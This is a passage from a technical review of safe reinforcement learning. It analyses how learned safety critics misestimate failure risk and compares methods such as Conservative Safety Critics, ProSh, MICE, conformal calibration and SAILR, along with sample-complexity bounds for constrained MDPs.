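At the start of training, a critic has few or no failures to learn from. If no recorded step ends in a failure, a score of 0 for every action fits the data perfectly, so this error is always an underestimate. Episodes also usually end at the first failure, which leaves a related gap in the data. Chen and colleagues found that their network did not learn the safety value of states outside the safe set because it had no data from there. A backup policy that relies on such a network gets little useful guidance once the system has left the safe set.

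A critic can also have plenty of data on a state but none on a particular action. Suppose a car has always braked gently before a certain bend. The critic has no data on full throttle there, so its network extrapolates, and the estimate may be too high or too low.

Most training targets include the network's own score for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. Training therefore copies an error in one state into the states that lead to it. If every target is too low by $b$, the errors add up to $b/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a shortfall of 0.1 per step becomes a shortfall of 10 in the predicted total, which is 40% of a cost limit of 25. Bootstrapping doesn't itself push predictions up or down, but it amplifies existing errors in either direction.

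Policy updates also cause errors, because the critic's old risk scores describe a policy that the agent no longer follows. The scores are too low if the new policy is riskier and too high if it is safer. For example, a critic trained while a robot walked at 0.3 m/s will probably underestimate the danger of a stumble at 0.4 m/s.

Rare failures are hard to estimate even when the policy is fixed. Suppose an action fails once in a thousand times on average and the agent has tried it 500 times. There is a 61% chance that it has never failed, in which case the best-fitting score is 0. Otherwise, the best-fitting score is at least 0.002, which is twice the true failure rate. Such estimates are correct on average, but most of them are too low.

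A network also averages over situations that look alike. Suppose one patch of road in 50 is icy, the camera can't distinguish ice from wet tarmac, and hard braking leads to a crash half the time on ice and never elsewhere. The best-fitting score for hard braking is then 0.01 everywhere, although the true figure on ice is 0.5. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) note in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* that filters working from images have the same problem, because one internal state of the network may correspond to several true states, and the score for that internal state may not match the score of the worst true state.

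### Picking the safest-looking action

Even when a critic's errors average out to zero, an agent that picks the action with the lowest predicted risk tends to pick one whose risk is underestimated. Suppose an agent has 100 candidate actions, each with a true failure probability of 0.15, and the critic's scores have independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so the agent picks an action with a score of about 0.15 − 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. A filter that blocks actions with scores above 0.1 would allow this action, even though its true failure probability is 0.15.

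More candidates make this worse. The lowest score averages about 0.07 with 10 candidates and is slightly negative with 1,000. Resampling until an action passes has a similar effect. A single action of this kind passes a threshold of 0.1 only 16% of the time, but an agent that can draw up to 100 times is almost certain to find one that passes. The effect is usually smaller with real critics, because similar actions tend to have similar errors. If the actions differ in risk, choosing a low score also helps to find the safer ones.

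Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, describe the same effect inside training. When a policy is over its cost limit, an algorithm such as CPO shifts it towards actions with a lower predicted cost, and some of these have a low prediction only because of an error. In the version of Q-learning that minimises cost, each target uses the lowest score among the next actions. Even if the noise $\eta$ averages to zero,

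$$E\left[\min_{a'}\left(Q_C(s',a') + \eta_{a'}\right)\right] \le \min_{a'} Q_C(s',a'),$$

and bootstrapping passes the shortfall back to earlier states.

To check whether this bias occurs in practice, Gao and colleagues trained agents with two widely used methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian, the second of which adjusts its penalty using a standard feedback controller. They compared the critics' predictions with the actual discounted cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes of the same policy. Both methods' critics consistently underestimated the cost during training in several environments.

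Reward critics tend to overestimate because the policy favors actions they overrate, so the algorithm TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower value. Applying this common technique to cost critics can make them underestimate costs further, because the lower value is the less cautious one. If the two critics have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, taking the lower value understates the cost by about 0.028 on average.

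### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj and colleagues designed Conservative Safety Critics (CSC) to err on the side of caution. They started from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for learning from recorded data that lowers the predicted reward of actions the data do not cover. CSC reverses the sign, so training raises the predicted danger of those actions instead. The critic minimises

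$$\alpha\left(-E_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\left[Q_C(s,a)\right] + E_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q_C(s,a)\right]\right) + \frac{1}{2}E_D\left[\left(Q_C(s,a) - y\right)^2\right],$$

where $D$ is the set of recorded steps, $\pi$ the current policy, $y$ the usual bootstrapped target and $\alpha$ the weight of the pessimism. The bracket after $\alpha$ raises the scores of actions that the policy proposes and lowers the scores of actions in the data. If the policy proposes actions exactly as often as they occur in the data, the two effects cancel.

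If the critic were a table with a separate entry for every action, one could find the minimum by setting the derivative to zero:

$$Q_C(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\mu(a|s)$ is the action's share of the recorded steps in that state. The experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$. With that value, an action that makes up 10% of the data and 20% of the policy's proposals has 0.5 added to its score. An action that makes up 10% of the data and 5% of the proposals has 0.25 subtracted. Averaged over the policy's proposals, the adjustment is never negative, so the critic is pessimistic on average. It can still be too optimistic about a particular action, as Chen and colleagues also point out, and a filter that looks for low scores will tend to find such actions. They are at least familiar ones, with more data behind their scores.

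Like SQRL, CSC filters by resampling actions from the policy. Its threshold is

$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\left(\chi - \hat V_C\right),$$

where $\chi$ is the failure probability that the designer permits per episode and $\hat V_C$ the average number of failures per episode in the last round of training. In practice, the agent draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest score, even if none of them passes.

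With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\chi = 0.03$, the threshold is at most 0.0003, and it is negative whenever more than 3% of the last round's episodes ended in failure. Typical network errors of even 0.01 are much larger than the difference between 0.0003 and 0, so in effect the filter mostly ranks the 100 actions, as in the example above. The critic would have to overestimate risk by about 2.5 standard deviations of its noise to keep the top-ranked action's score from understating that action's risk.

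CSC also uses the critic to train the policy. It takes CPO's constraint but replaces the true cost advantages with the critic's exaggerated ones. It keeps the limit on how far each update may move the policy and enforces the constraint with a Lagrange penalty.

### The failure bound in numbers

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each policy update, with high probability, the new policy's failure probability satisfies

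$$V_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le \zeta + \chi - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\epsilon_C\,\gamma\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and $\Delta$ is how much the critic overstates the cost advantage on average. The last term comes from CPO's bound, where $\delta$ is the trust region size and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage.

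The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$. If $\epsilon_C$ is 0.01, the last term is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.141}{0.0001} \approx 14.$$

A probability is never above 1, so a term of 14 alone makes the bound useless. To bring the term down to 0.03, $\epsilon_C$ would have to be about 0.00002.

The pessimism is supposed to cancel this term, since $\Delta$ is subtracted. To cancel 14, $\Delta$ has to be 0.14, but then the average score would be above 0.1, and hardly any action would pass a threshold of 0.0003. The paper's own condition is even harder to meet. Nobody can know $\epsilon_C$ before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume only that it is at most 2. With their settings, the condition then requires $\Delta$ to exceed 28, which is impossible because they also limit the scores to at most 1.

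They acknowledge part of this problem. An extremely pessimistic critic would leave the agent with no permitted action, so the agent stops drawing candidate actions after 100 tries. They concede that the guarantee therefore fails early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate. Another of their theorems limits the total number of failures in $T$ steps to a multiple of $\sqrt{|S||A|T}$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Both numbers are infinite for a robot whose joints move continuously, so the theorem gives no finite limit in that case.

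### What CSC achieved

The experiments, which used five simulated tasks, are better evidence for CSC than the theorems are. In two tasks, a point or a car had to cross an area with traps, and "died" after spending too many steps inside them. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or without letting it leave a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a controller that could already keep it standing.

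Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared CSC with CPO, an unconstrained algorithm, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 per failure, and a filter based on an ensemble of 20 critics. CSC reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. CPO and the ensemble also ended up with almost no failures, but CSC reached that point much sooner. Stricter limits reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with a limit of zero, quite a few failures occurred at first, and failure rates took about 500 episodes to drop below the chosen limits.

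It is less clear that pessimism caused the improvement. Bharadhwaj and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the weight of the pessimism, a hundredfold (0.05, 0.5 and 5) and found nearly the same performance. A good part of the improvement may therefore come from choosing the lowest-scoring of 100 actions, despite the selection effect. In the car task, they also gave every method 1,000 recorded steps labelled as safe or unsafe. All the methods then failed less often, and CSC benefited particularly.

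### Comparing critics with the truth

Chen and colleagues' comparison of learning rules also shows what kind of errors the critics made. In their double integrator task, a particle has to stay between positions −1 and 1 and can accelerate by at most 1 in either direction. At speed $v$ it needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop, so from position 0 it can stop in time at speeds up to about 1.41.

SQRL's scores largely matched the true safe set on this system, but only with a well-chosen threshold. In theory the threshold should be 0, because Chen and colleagues scored each state assuming that the best possible controller takes over, and that controller never fails from a safe state. CSC's rule overestimated the danger, as intended, but by different amounts in different states, which seemed to follow the slope of the true safety value. If a critic overestimates danger evenly, the ranking of states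 doesn't change and a higher threshold corrects the error. Uneven overestimates can score safe states as more dangerous than unsafe ones, which no threshold can correct. This would explain why CSC's rule ranked states less accurately than SQRL's. Chen and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 5 for CSC's rule and chose 0.01, the least pessimistic.

The test put CSC at a disadvantage, though. The best controller for the double integrator always accelerates as hard as it can in one direction or the other. The data came from random actions and contained few like these, so the rule probably raised the scores of the actions that keep the particle safe. In CSC's own experiments, the policy is much closer to the data.

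### A guarantee that includes the critic's error

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) bounds how much a critic's error can add to the cost. Its method, ProSh, gives the agent a budget for future cost and updates that budget at every step. A critic $Q_b$ estimates the lowest future cost still achievable after each action. A filter then checks whether the policy's plan fits the budget. The paper calls this filter a shield, although it uses no model of the environment. If the plan doesn't fit, the filter mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, just often enough to bring the average back to the budget.

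For example, suppose there is no discounting, the remaining budget is 10, the proposed action leads to a cost of 14 and the safest action leads to a cost of 4. The filter picks the safest action 40% of the time, which makes the expected cost 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 4 = 10. If the critic wrongly estimates the proposed action's cost as 10, the filter always allows that action and the expected cost is 14.

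For a starting budget $x_0$ that is not below what the critic considers achievable, the expected discounted cost satisfies

$$C \le x_0 + \frac{2\Delta_b}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount for costs and $\Delta_b$ the critic's largest error for any state and action. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$ and a budget of 10, an error of 0.01 allows a cost of 12, and an error of 0.05 allows 20. A designer can compensate by starting the agent with a smaller budget.

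This bound is far more useful than CSC's because it divides by $1-\gamma$ only once, as does the bound for SAILR, a filter based on cost advantages. At a discount of 0.99, that gives a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. But $\Delta_b$ is the worst error anywhere, which nobody can measure for a neural network on a continuous task. It would also have to be tiny when the limit is on rare failures. For the bound to guarantee that a failure limit of 0.03 is exceeded by at most 0.03, the critic's error must not be above 0.00015 anywhere. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list conditions under which $\Delta_b$ shrinks to zero, such as Q-learning in a table with enough exploration. Those conditions give little information about the size of $\Delta_b$ early in training, when the critic is at its worst.

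ProSh's implementation builds on TD3 but replaces the lower of the two critics' values with a blend of the lower value and the average, to counter TD3's underestimation of cost. The tests covered six simulated tasks, with cost limits of 10 or 5 and three runs per method. On two running tasks with a speed limit, ProSh stayed within the cost limit throughout training. On two tasks that involved circling inside a boundary, it did so after a short initial period. CPO exceeded the limit at some point on all four tasks.

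Staying safe sometimes reduced reward. On a task where a simple robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, ProSh kept its average cost under the limit, though not reliably, and got less reward than CPO. PPO-Saute, which adds the remaining cost budget to the state, was the only method that stayed safe on this task, but it got almost no reward. On one of the running tasks, however, PPO-Saute was safe and got the most reward.

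### Adding caution, and what it costs

An ensemble is a more direct way to find out where a critic lacks data. One trains several critics from different random starting points and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *Don't Trade Off Safety* scores an action by the average of the critics plus $k$ standard deviations. If four critics return 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10, the average is 0.05 and the standard deviation about 0.03. With $k = 2$ the score is 0.11, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 rejects an action that it would have accepted on the average alone. The paper acknowledges that this shrinks the set of permitted policies. An ensemble also can't detect a danger that is missing from all the data, because critics trained without any examples of failure may all return 0.

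Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, stores states in which the agent incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to new states that resemble them. It increases the extra cost when the critic has been underestimating costs and reduces it when the critic has been overestimating them. In their tests, the critic's bias moved close to zero, and the agents violated the limits much less often than with the earlier methods while earning similar reward. On four running tasks with speed limits, MICE stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

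Gao and colleagues also replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 everywhere. All three versions earned less reward, and the agent with a constant of 5 violated the limit more often than the one with 3. More pessimism is therefore not always safer, and where it is added seems to matter. The agent also has to visit unsafe states to fill the memory, so they suggest using recorded data where such visits are too expensive.

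The simplest remedy is to require a higher score before an action passes the filter. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) did this in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, using the Q-learning filter trained on a rescaled penalty. The filter gives safer actions higher scores, with a theoretical boundary at 0. In their Dubins car test, the shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden zone. A parameter search found 67.38 to be the best threshold. The table shows averages over ten runs.

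| Method | Average return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 46.38 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.37 | 85.5% |
| Safety filter, threshold 67.38 | 7.08 | 100% |
| Lagrange penalty | 2.84 | 100% |
| Large fixed penalty | −2.10 | 100% |

Of the three methods without violations, the filter had the highest return, but it was 85% lower than that of the agent with no safety measure. Part of that loss comes from safety itself, since the car has to go around the zone. The rest comes from the raised threshold, and return fell as Sue and colleagues raised it further.

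One soft robotic limb had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. Its safety filter was trained in a learned simulator with a typical error of about 15 degrees, and the filter needed a threshold of 90 to work on the real limb. At that threshold, it kept the limb inside the boundary but was very conservative. A higher threshold also helps only if the critic ranks states roughly correctly. If the critic scores an irrecoverable state as very safe, a threshold high enough to block that state will block nearly everything else too.

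### Measuring the error on held-out data

One can measure the critic's errors on data it did not train on, rather than guess how much caution to add. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) do this in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a margin for future ones. They take one random state from each held-out trajectory, run the backup policy from there and compare the result with the critic's predicted reachability value, counting only overestimates of safety as errors.

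Suppose there are 99 calibration states and the designer wants the correction to be sufficient 95% of the time. She sorts the errors and takes the 95th smallest. If it is 0.8 metres, the filter subtracts 0.8 from every predicted safety margin. An action with a predicted margin of 0.5 metres then has a corrected margin of −0.3, and the backup policy takes over. The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 states, the figure for a particular set typically differs from it by about two percentage points.

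The correction is the same everywhere, so it is too large where the critic is accurate and too small where it is poor. The method also assumes that the held-out states resemble those the filter will encounter in use. Tabbara and colleagues point out that the correction can break this assumption, because it changes when the filter intervenes and therefore which states the system reaches. They add a second stage in which they run the corrected filter from new starting states, record the smallest safety margin on each trajectory, and calibrate again on those margins. This gives a guarantee for whole trajectories if later starting states come from the same distribution. Without a good simulator, both stages need real trajectories, some of which may end in failure.

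Another version of the filter uses an ensemble of calibrated critics and lets the task policy act if any critic's corrected margin is positive. This brings back selection on error, because one critic that overstates safety can be enough to let an unsafe action through. If each of five critics has a 5% chance of overstating safety after the correction, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 25%. The second calibration stage accounts for this because it tests the combined filter.

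Huriot and colleagues adjust the margin while the system is running. At each step, their filter compares the critic's last score with the target calculated from the state that followed. It then updates the error rate $\alpha_t$ that it currently tolerates:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate that the designer accepts, $\lambda$ a step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the critic overstated safety by more than the current margin and 0 otherwise. A lower $\alpha_t$ means a larger margin. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, one error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.095 and a step without an error raises it by 0.005, so it takes 19 good steps to undo one bad one.

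In simulations of a car and a navigation task, this filter had fewer violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike the training data. The theory guarantees only that the share of errors approaches $\alpha$ in the long run. With the numbers above and a starting value of 0.05, the share is within about 1 percentage point of 5% after 1,000 steps, but could still be above 15% after 100 steps.

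The target also contains the critic's own score for the next state. If the critic overrates a stretch of states by the same amount, consecutive scores remain consistent, and the error appears only once the measured distance to danger falls below the score. Since the 5% refers to steps, the errors may all occur in the few steps when the car is close to the wall.

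## What a learned predictor costs in environment interaction

More data would correct many of a critic's errors, but it has to include failures. Suppose one robot topples when it leans by 20 degrees and another only at 30. If neither has ever leaned by more than 15, every recorded step has the label 0, and no learning rule can distinguish the two robots. This is why Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede that an agent with only a yes-or-no failure signal and no earlier data has to fail a few times. The less often the agent fails, the more interaction it needs to collect those failures.

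### Counting failures

If one episode in 1,000 ends in a failure, collecting 100 failures takes about 100,000 episodes. At 500 steps per episode, the length Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, that is 50 million environment interactions. A robot that acts ten times a second would need about 58 days, running continuously, to complete them.

A hundred failures is also a small sample. A failure rate estimated from $n$ failures has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 failures give the overall rate to within about 10%. If the robot has ten equally common ways of failing, the critic's training data contain only about ten examples of each.

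Collecting failures takes much less interaction early in training. An agent that fails in half its episodes collects 100 failures in about 200 episodes. But those failures come from a poor policy, and the critic's scores go out of date as the policy changes. A critic can quickly learn that it is unsafe for a robot to throw itself on the floor, but it takes far longer to learn which of a careful robot's steps is risky.

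Checking that an agent is safe takes interaction too. Suppose the designer wants 95% confidence that fewer than one episode in 1,000 ends in a failure. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of $n$ episodes without a failure would be $0.999^n$, which falls below 5% at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

About 3,000 episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a policy fails at most once in 1,000 episodes. If one failure occurs, the test needs about 4,700 episodes. A policy that fails once in 2,000 episodes, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. A model-based filter needs the same test unless the designer relies on a proof about the model instead.

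A graded danger signal makes a safety critic easier to train. In the car task of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the car starts each episode with 25 health points, loses one for every step in a trap and dies at zero. In their main experiments, the critic gets a signal only when the car dies. In an additional experiment, it gets a signal for every lost point, so a car can provide 24 useful examples from 24 steps in traps without dying.

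### A model with 28 coefficients

To explain how SPICE works, Anderson and colleagues use a robot that moves in a plane. Its state consists of two positions and two velocities, its action sets two accelerations, and one corner of the plane is unsafe. A linear one-step model of this robot has the form

$$s' = As + Bu + c,$$

where $s$ is the state and $u$ the action. $A$ has 16 coefficients, $B$ has 8 and $c$ has 4, which makes 28. Each transition provides four equations, one for each variable of the next state, so seven noise-free transitions determine the whole model. They have to be in general position, which here means that the seven vectors $(s, u, 1)$ are linearly independent. An engineer could record one step from rest at the origin with no acceleration, then six more that each change a single position, velocity or acceleration. At 0.1 seconds per step, that is 0.7 seconds of motion,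 and all of it can take place far from the unsafe corner.

A program can then calculate which actions lead into the corner, even though the robot has never been there. A critic trained only on a yes-or-no signal learns this from the robot entering the corner at various speeds and from various directions.

The example is a very favourable case for models. Noise raises the number of transitions needed, but all of them can still be safe. If each velocity update contains a random error drawn uniformly from −0.01 to 0.01, estimating a constant term with a standard error of 0.0005 requires averaging about 130 transitions.

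Nonlinear motion is harder to learn. A quadratic model of the same robot has 28 coefficients for each of the four predicted variables, 112 in total, and needs 28 transitions. That is still very few, but the model is only appropriate if the motion really is quadratic. A neural network doesn't have this restriction, but it is reliable only near its training data. If the robot behaves differently at high speed, that data must include transitions recorded at high speed.

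Contact can remove the model's advantage because it changes the motion abruptly. A robot arm can push a block across a table a thousand times without producing any data on how the block tips over. If tipping is the unsafe event, a model fitted to sliding blocks will predict more sliding and be wrong where the filter depends on it. To correct the model, somebody has to tip the block, or at least tilt it and catch it. Even then, the model has a small advantage over a critic with a yes-or-no signal, because it can learn from a block that tilts without falling, which gives the critic no failure to learn from.

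With camera images, the critic may well have the easier task, because it still has to predict only one number. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, so a linear model that predicts each image from the previous one has about 151 million coefficients. A single image also doesn't show how fast anything is moving, and the designer would have to define the unsafe set in terms of pixels.

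### Three advantages that comparisons mix

Anderson and colleagues argue that SPICE is sample-efficient because a shield covering several future steps needs only enough data to learn a one-step model. But this smaller data requirement is only one of three possible reasons why a model-based method does better in an experiment.

The reason they give concerns the judge, meaning whatever decides if an action is safe. A one-step model may need far fewer interactions than a network that predicts long-term harm. (One of SAILR's networks learned from ten million training points.)

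Another possible reason is that SPICE trains its policy on simulated steps from the same model it uses for its shield. Suppose an agent needs a million steps to learn a task and takes 900,000 of them in the model. It takes the other 100,000 in the real environment, so at the same risk per real step it would crash a tenth as many times as an agent that does all its learning there, even if its safety filter had no effect.

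The remaining reason is that SPICE gets the unsafe set in advance, as a list of linear inequalities, while CSC has to discover it by entering unsafe states. The designer supplies this information, so the advantage doesn't come from the learning method. A critic could also use the inequalities if someone labelled recorded or simulated states with them.

An experimenter can remove the advantage of practice by training both policies only on real steps or both inside the same model, and the advantage of information by giving both judges the unsafe set. Counting violations over the same number of real steps helps only partly, because the policy with more practice improves sooner, and improvement may make it more careful or just faster.

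Bharadhwaj and colleagues excluded methods that need a function for checking whether a state is safe, a safe default policy or the location of the unsafe states. This made the comparison fairer to CSC, but it can't show how CSC would perform against a method that has such information, or how much CSC would gain from that information.

### Bounds on the number of samples

Mathematical results on CMDPs allow a cleaner comparison because both kinds of method get the same information. These results mostly measure the data needed to find a good policy, not the harm done while collecting it.

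Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, assume $S$ states, $A$ actions and a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action on request. The reward and cost functions are given, so only the transition probabilities have to be learned. Their algorithm requests the same number of samples for every combination of state and action, fits a table of probabilities and solves the CMDP in this learned model. Suppose the policy's reward may be $\varepsilon$ below the best permitted one, and its expected cost may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$. The number of samples is then, apart from constants and logarithms,

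$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

No algorithm can do better even on problems without a safety limit, so at this level of strictness safety costs almost nothing extra. If the expected cost has to stay within the limit exactly, the number rises to

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

and Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. The Slater constant $\zeta$ is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve.

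The second number is $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$ times the first. If the cost of each step is at most 1, the discounted total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $(1-\gamma)\zeta$ is the gap as a share of the largest possible total. Staying exactly within the limit takes 100 times as many samples when the gap is 10%, and 10,000 times as many when it is 1%. Since costs are never negative, the gap can't be larger than the limit itself, so a strict limit forces a small gap and requires many more samples. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) derives the same $1/\zeta^2$ factor for agents that maximise average reward per step.

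These results fit poorly with the example of the 28 coefficients. The algorithm samples every action in every state, including the fatal ones, which is harmless only in a simulator. A table also takes a very large number of samples to learn. Dividing each of the robot's four state variables into ten intervals and each acceleration into five gives 10,000 states and 25 actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, which is 1% of the largest possible return, the first formula gives 250 billion samples. Seven transitions were enough in the earlier example because somebody knew that the robot's motion was linear. Most of the saving came from that knowledge, and the model was only the way to use it.

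A real robot can't jump to an arbitrary state, but Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that this makes little difference to how many samples a model-based learner needs. With episodes of $H$ steps, their algorithm needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if small violations of the limit are allowed and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ if none are. Both match the known lower bounds for easier versions of the problem. The algorithm explores by subtracting a bonus from the cost of actions it has rarely tried, so unfamiliar actions look safer than they are, which is the opposite of CSC's pessimism. For the strict version, it compensates by tightening the limit. The guarantee of zero violation applies only to the expected cost of the final policy, so individual episodes during learning may still exceed the limit.

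Model-free methods used to look much worse. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) introduced Triple-Q, the first model-free algorithm that needed no simulator and had guarantees for both reward and constraint. Triple-Q keeps a table of future reward, a table for the constraint and a running estimate of how far the agent has exceeded the limit. As this estimate grows, the algorithm gives the constraint more weight when choosing actions.

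Over $K$ episodes, Triple-Q earns less total reward than the best permitted policy, and the gap grows as $K^{4/5}$, ignoring other factors. Model-based algorithms had already achieved $K^{1/2}$. Triple-Q's average gap per episode therefore shrinks as $K^{-1/5}$ instead of $K^{-1/2}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many episodes instead of 100.

The published condition for Triple-Q's safety guarantee also requires more than $10^{24}$ episodes for a problem with ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a Slater constant of 1. This figure omits a logarithmic factor that would increase it further. The guarantee covers total constraint violation over all episodes, so cautious episodes late in training can offset dangerous ones at the start.

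Later work has narrowed this gap. Zhou, Wei and Ying (2023), in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, achieve $K^{1/2}$ without a model. They use the fact that a CMDP with $N$ constraints has an optimal policy that randomizes its action in at most $N$ situations and is deterministic in the rest. Their algorithm uses short runs of Triple-Q to eliminate unnecessary actions, then learns how to mix the few remaining policies. The proof requires the problem to be "well-separated", a technical condition that real tasks may not meet.

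With a simulator, model-free sample bounds are no longer worse than model-based ones. In 2022 the best model-free bound for the relaxed problem was still $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the model-based bound of Vaswani and colleagues, or 10,000 times at $\gamma = 0.99$. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) gives a model-free algorithm that matches the model-based bounds for both the relaxed and the strict problem. The algorithm also works with infinitely many states if rewards, costs and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. The number of samples then grows with $d^2$ instead of the number of states.

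The best theoretical evidence for models comes from linear control, where the model has the right form from the start. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) compares two ways to estimate the future cost of a fixed controller, which is essentially what a safety critic does. One method fits a linear model to the observed transitions and calculates the cost from it. The other fits the cost function directly by making successive estimates consistent, much as a critic does. For one family of systems with $n$ state variables, the squared error after $T$ steps is at most of order $n^2/T$ with the model and at least of order $n^3/T$ without it.

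The model-free method therefore needs about $n$ times as many steps for the same accuracy, up to a constant factor. That would be roughly 4 times as many for the robot in the plane and 50 times as many for a machine with 50 state variables. Intuitively, this is because each step gives the model $n$ measured numbers to fit but the cost function only one equation.

Tu and Recht also found a gap of several factors of the state and action dimensions when the task is to find a controller. That result covers a special family of systems in which the controller can cancel the whole state at every step and control effort is not penalized. Their comparisons also assume Gaussian noise and hold only in the limit of unlimited data. In one respect, though, they favor the model-free method, because it observes a cost at every step. A critic that learns only from rare failures gets much less information,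 so its disadvantage is probably larger.

### Getting the failures from somewhere else

The failures used to train a critic can come from outside the task itself. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest collecting them in a simulator, on a robot that moves slowly, or in training with a person present, or taking them from records of past incidents such as car accidents.

Recorded data helped both Recovery RL and CSC, but collecting it involved failures. In Recovery RL's maze data, more than a tenth of the steps were violations. CSC's 1,000 recorded steps also had to be labelled by hand, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues note is not cheap. These labels give the critic part of the information about the unsafe set that SPICE gets in advance. A fair comparison would let the model use the same recorded steps. For the robot in the plane, 1,000 steps are more than 140 times as many as a noise-free linear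 model needs.

Pretraining moves the failures to an earlier stage. By default, Srinivasan and colleagues used 500,000 steps to pretrain SQRL and another 500,000 to learn the new task. The navigation task used 50,000 pretraining steps and the cube task used a million, so about two thirds of the cube task's steps came before the failure count began. The designer also has to choose the safety discount and the threshold during pretraining, because trying out values on the real task would be unsafe. Testing every combination of three values for each on the walking robot would take nine runs, or 4.5 million steps.

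These steps damage nothing if they take place in a simulator. But a simulator is a dynamics model, and Wei and colleagues point out that a perfect simulator of a complex environment is often as hard to build as the model that model-free methods are meant to avoid. A critic pretrained in simulation therefore saves real interaction in the same way as a model-based method, and it inherits the simulator's errors, as the filter for the soft robotic limb did. SQRL's safety theorem avoids part of this problem by assuming that the pretraining data cover every state and action the agent meets later.

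Using one critic for several tasks reduces the number of pretraining steps per task. If a robot pretrains for 500,000 steps and then learns ten tasks, that averages 50,000 pretraining steps per task. Reuse can work because falling over is the same failure whether the robot is walking to a door or carrying a box. Besides the higher target speed, Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL with 25% more friction under the robot's feet. A reused critic can be too cautious for the new task, as it was when the simulated hand had to rotate the cube further than in pretraining.

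A one-step model is easier to reuse than a critic because it doesn't depend on the policy or the unsafe set. If the designer declares another part of the room off limits, with a model she only has to add it to the set. A critic has to be retrained, either on old data with new labels or, if the old data don't include that part of the room, on new violations. If the floor becomes slippery, both the model and the critic are out of date and need new steps on it.

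## One intervention rule run on a network and on a model

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) came close to comparing a critic and a model on equal terms in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. Their filter, SAILR, uses a danger score for each action and works the same way whatever produces the score. On one task, they ran it with scores from a neural network and with scores from a model. In both versions, the policy learned with the same algorithm (PPO) from the same number of real steps, and they supplied the unsafe set.

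### Comparing an action with the backup policy

SAILR uses a backup policy $\mu$, a threshold $\eta$, and a score $\bar Q(s,a)$. The score estimates the discounted probability of failure if the agent takes action $a$ and the backup policy acts from then on. From the score, SAILR calculates a cost advantage,

$$\bar A(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu),$$

where $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ is the score for letting the backup policy act at once. If the advantage is above $\eta$, the backup policy takes over. Otherwise the agent executes its own action.

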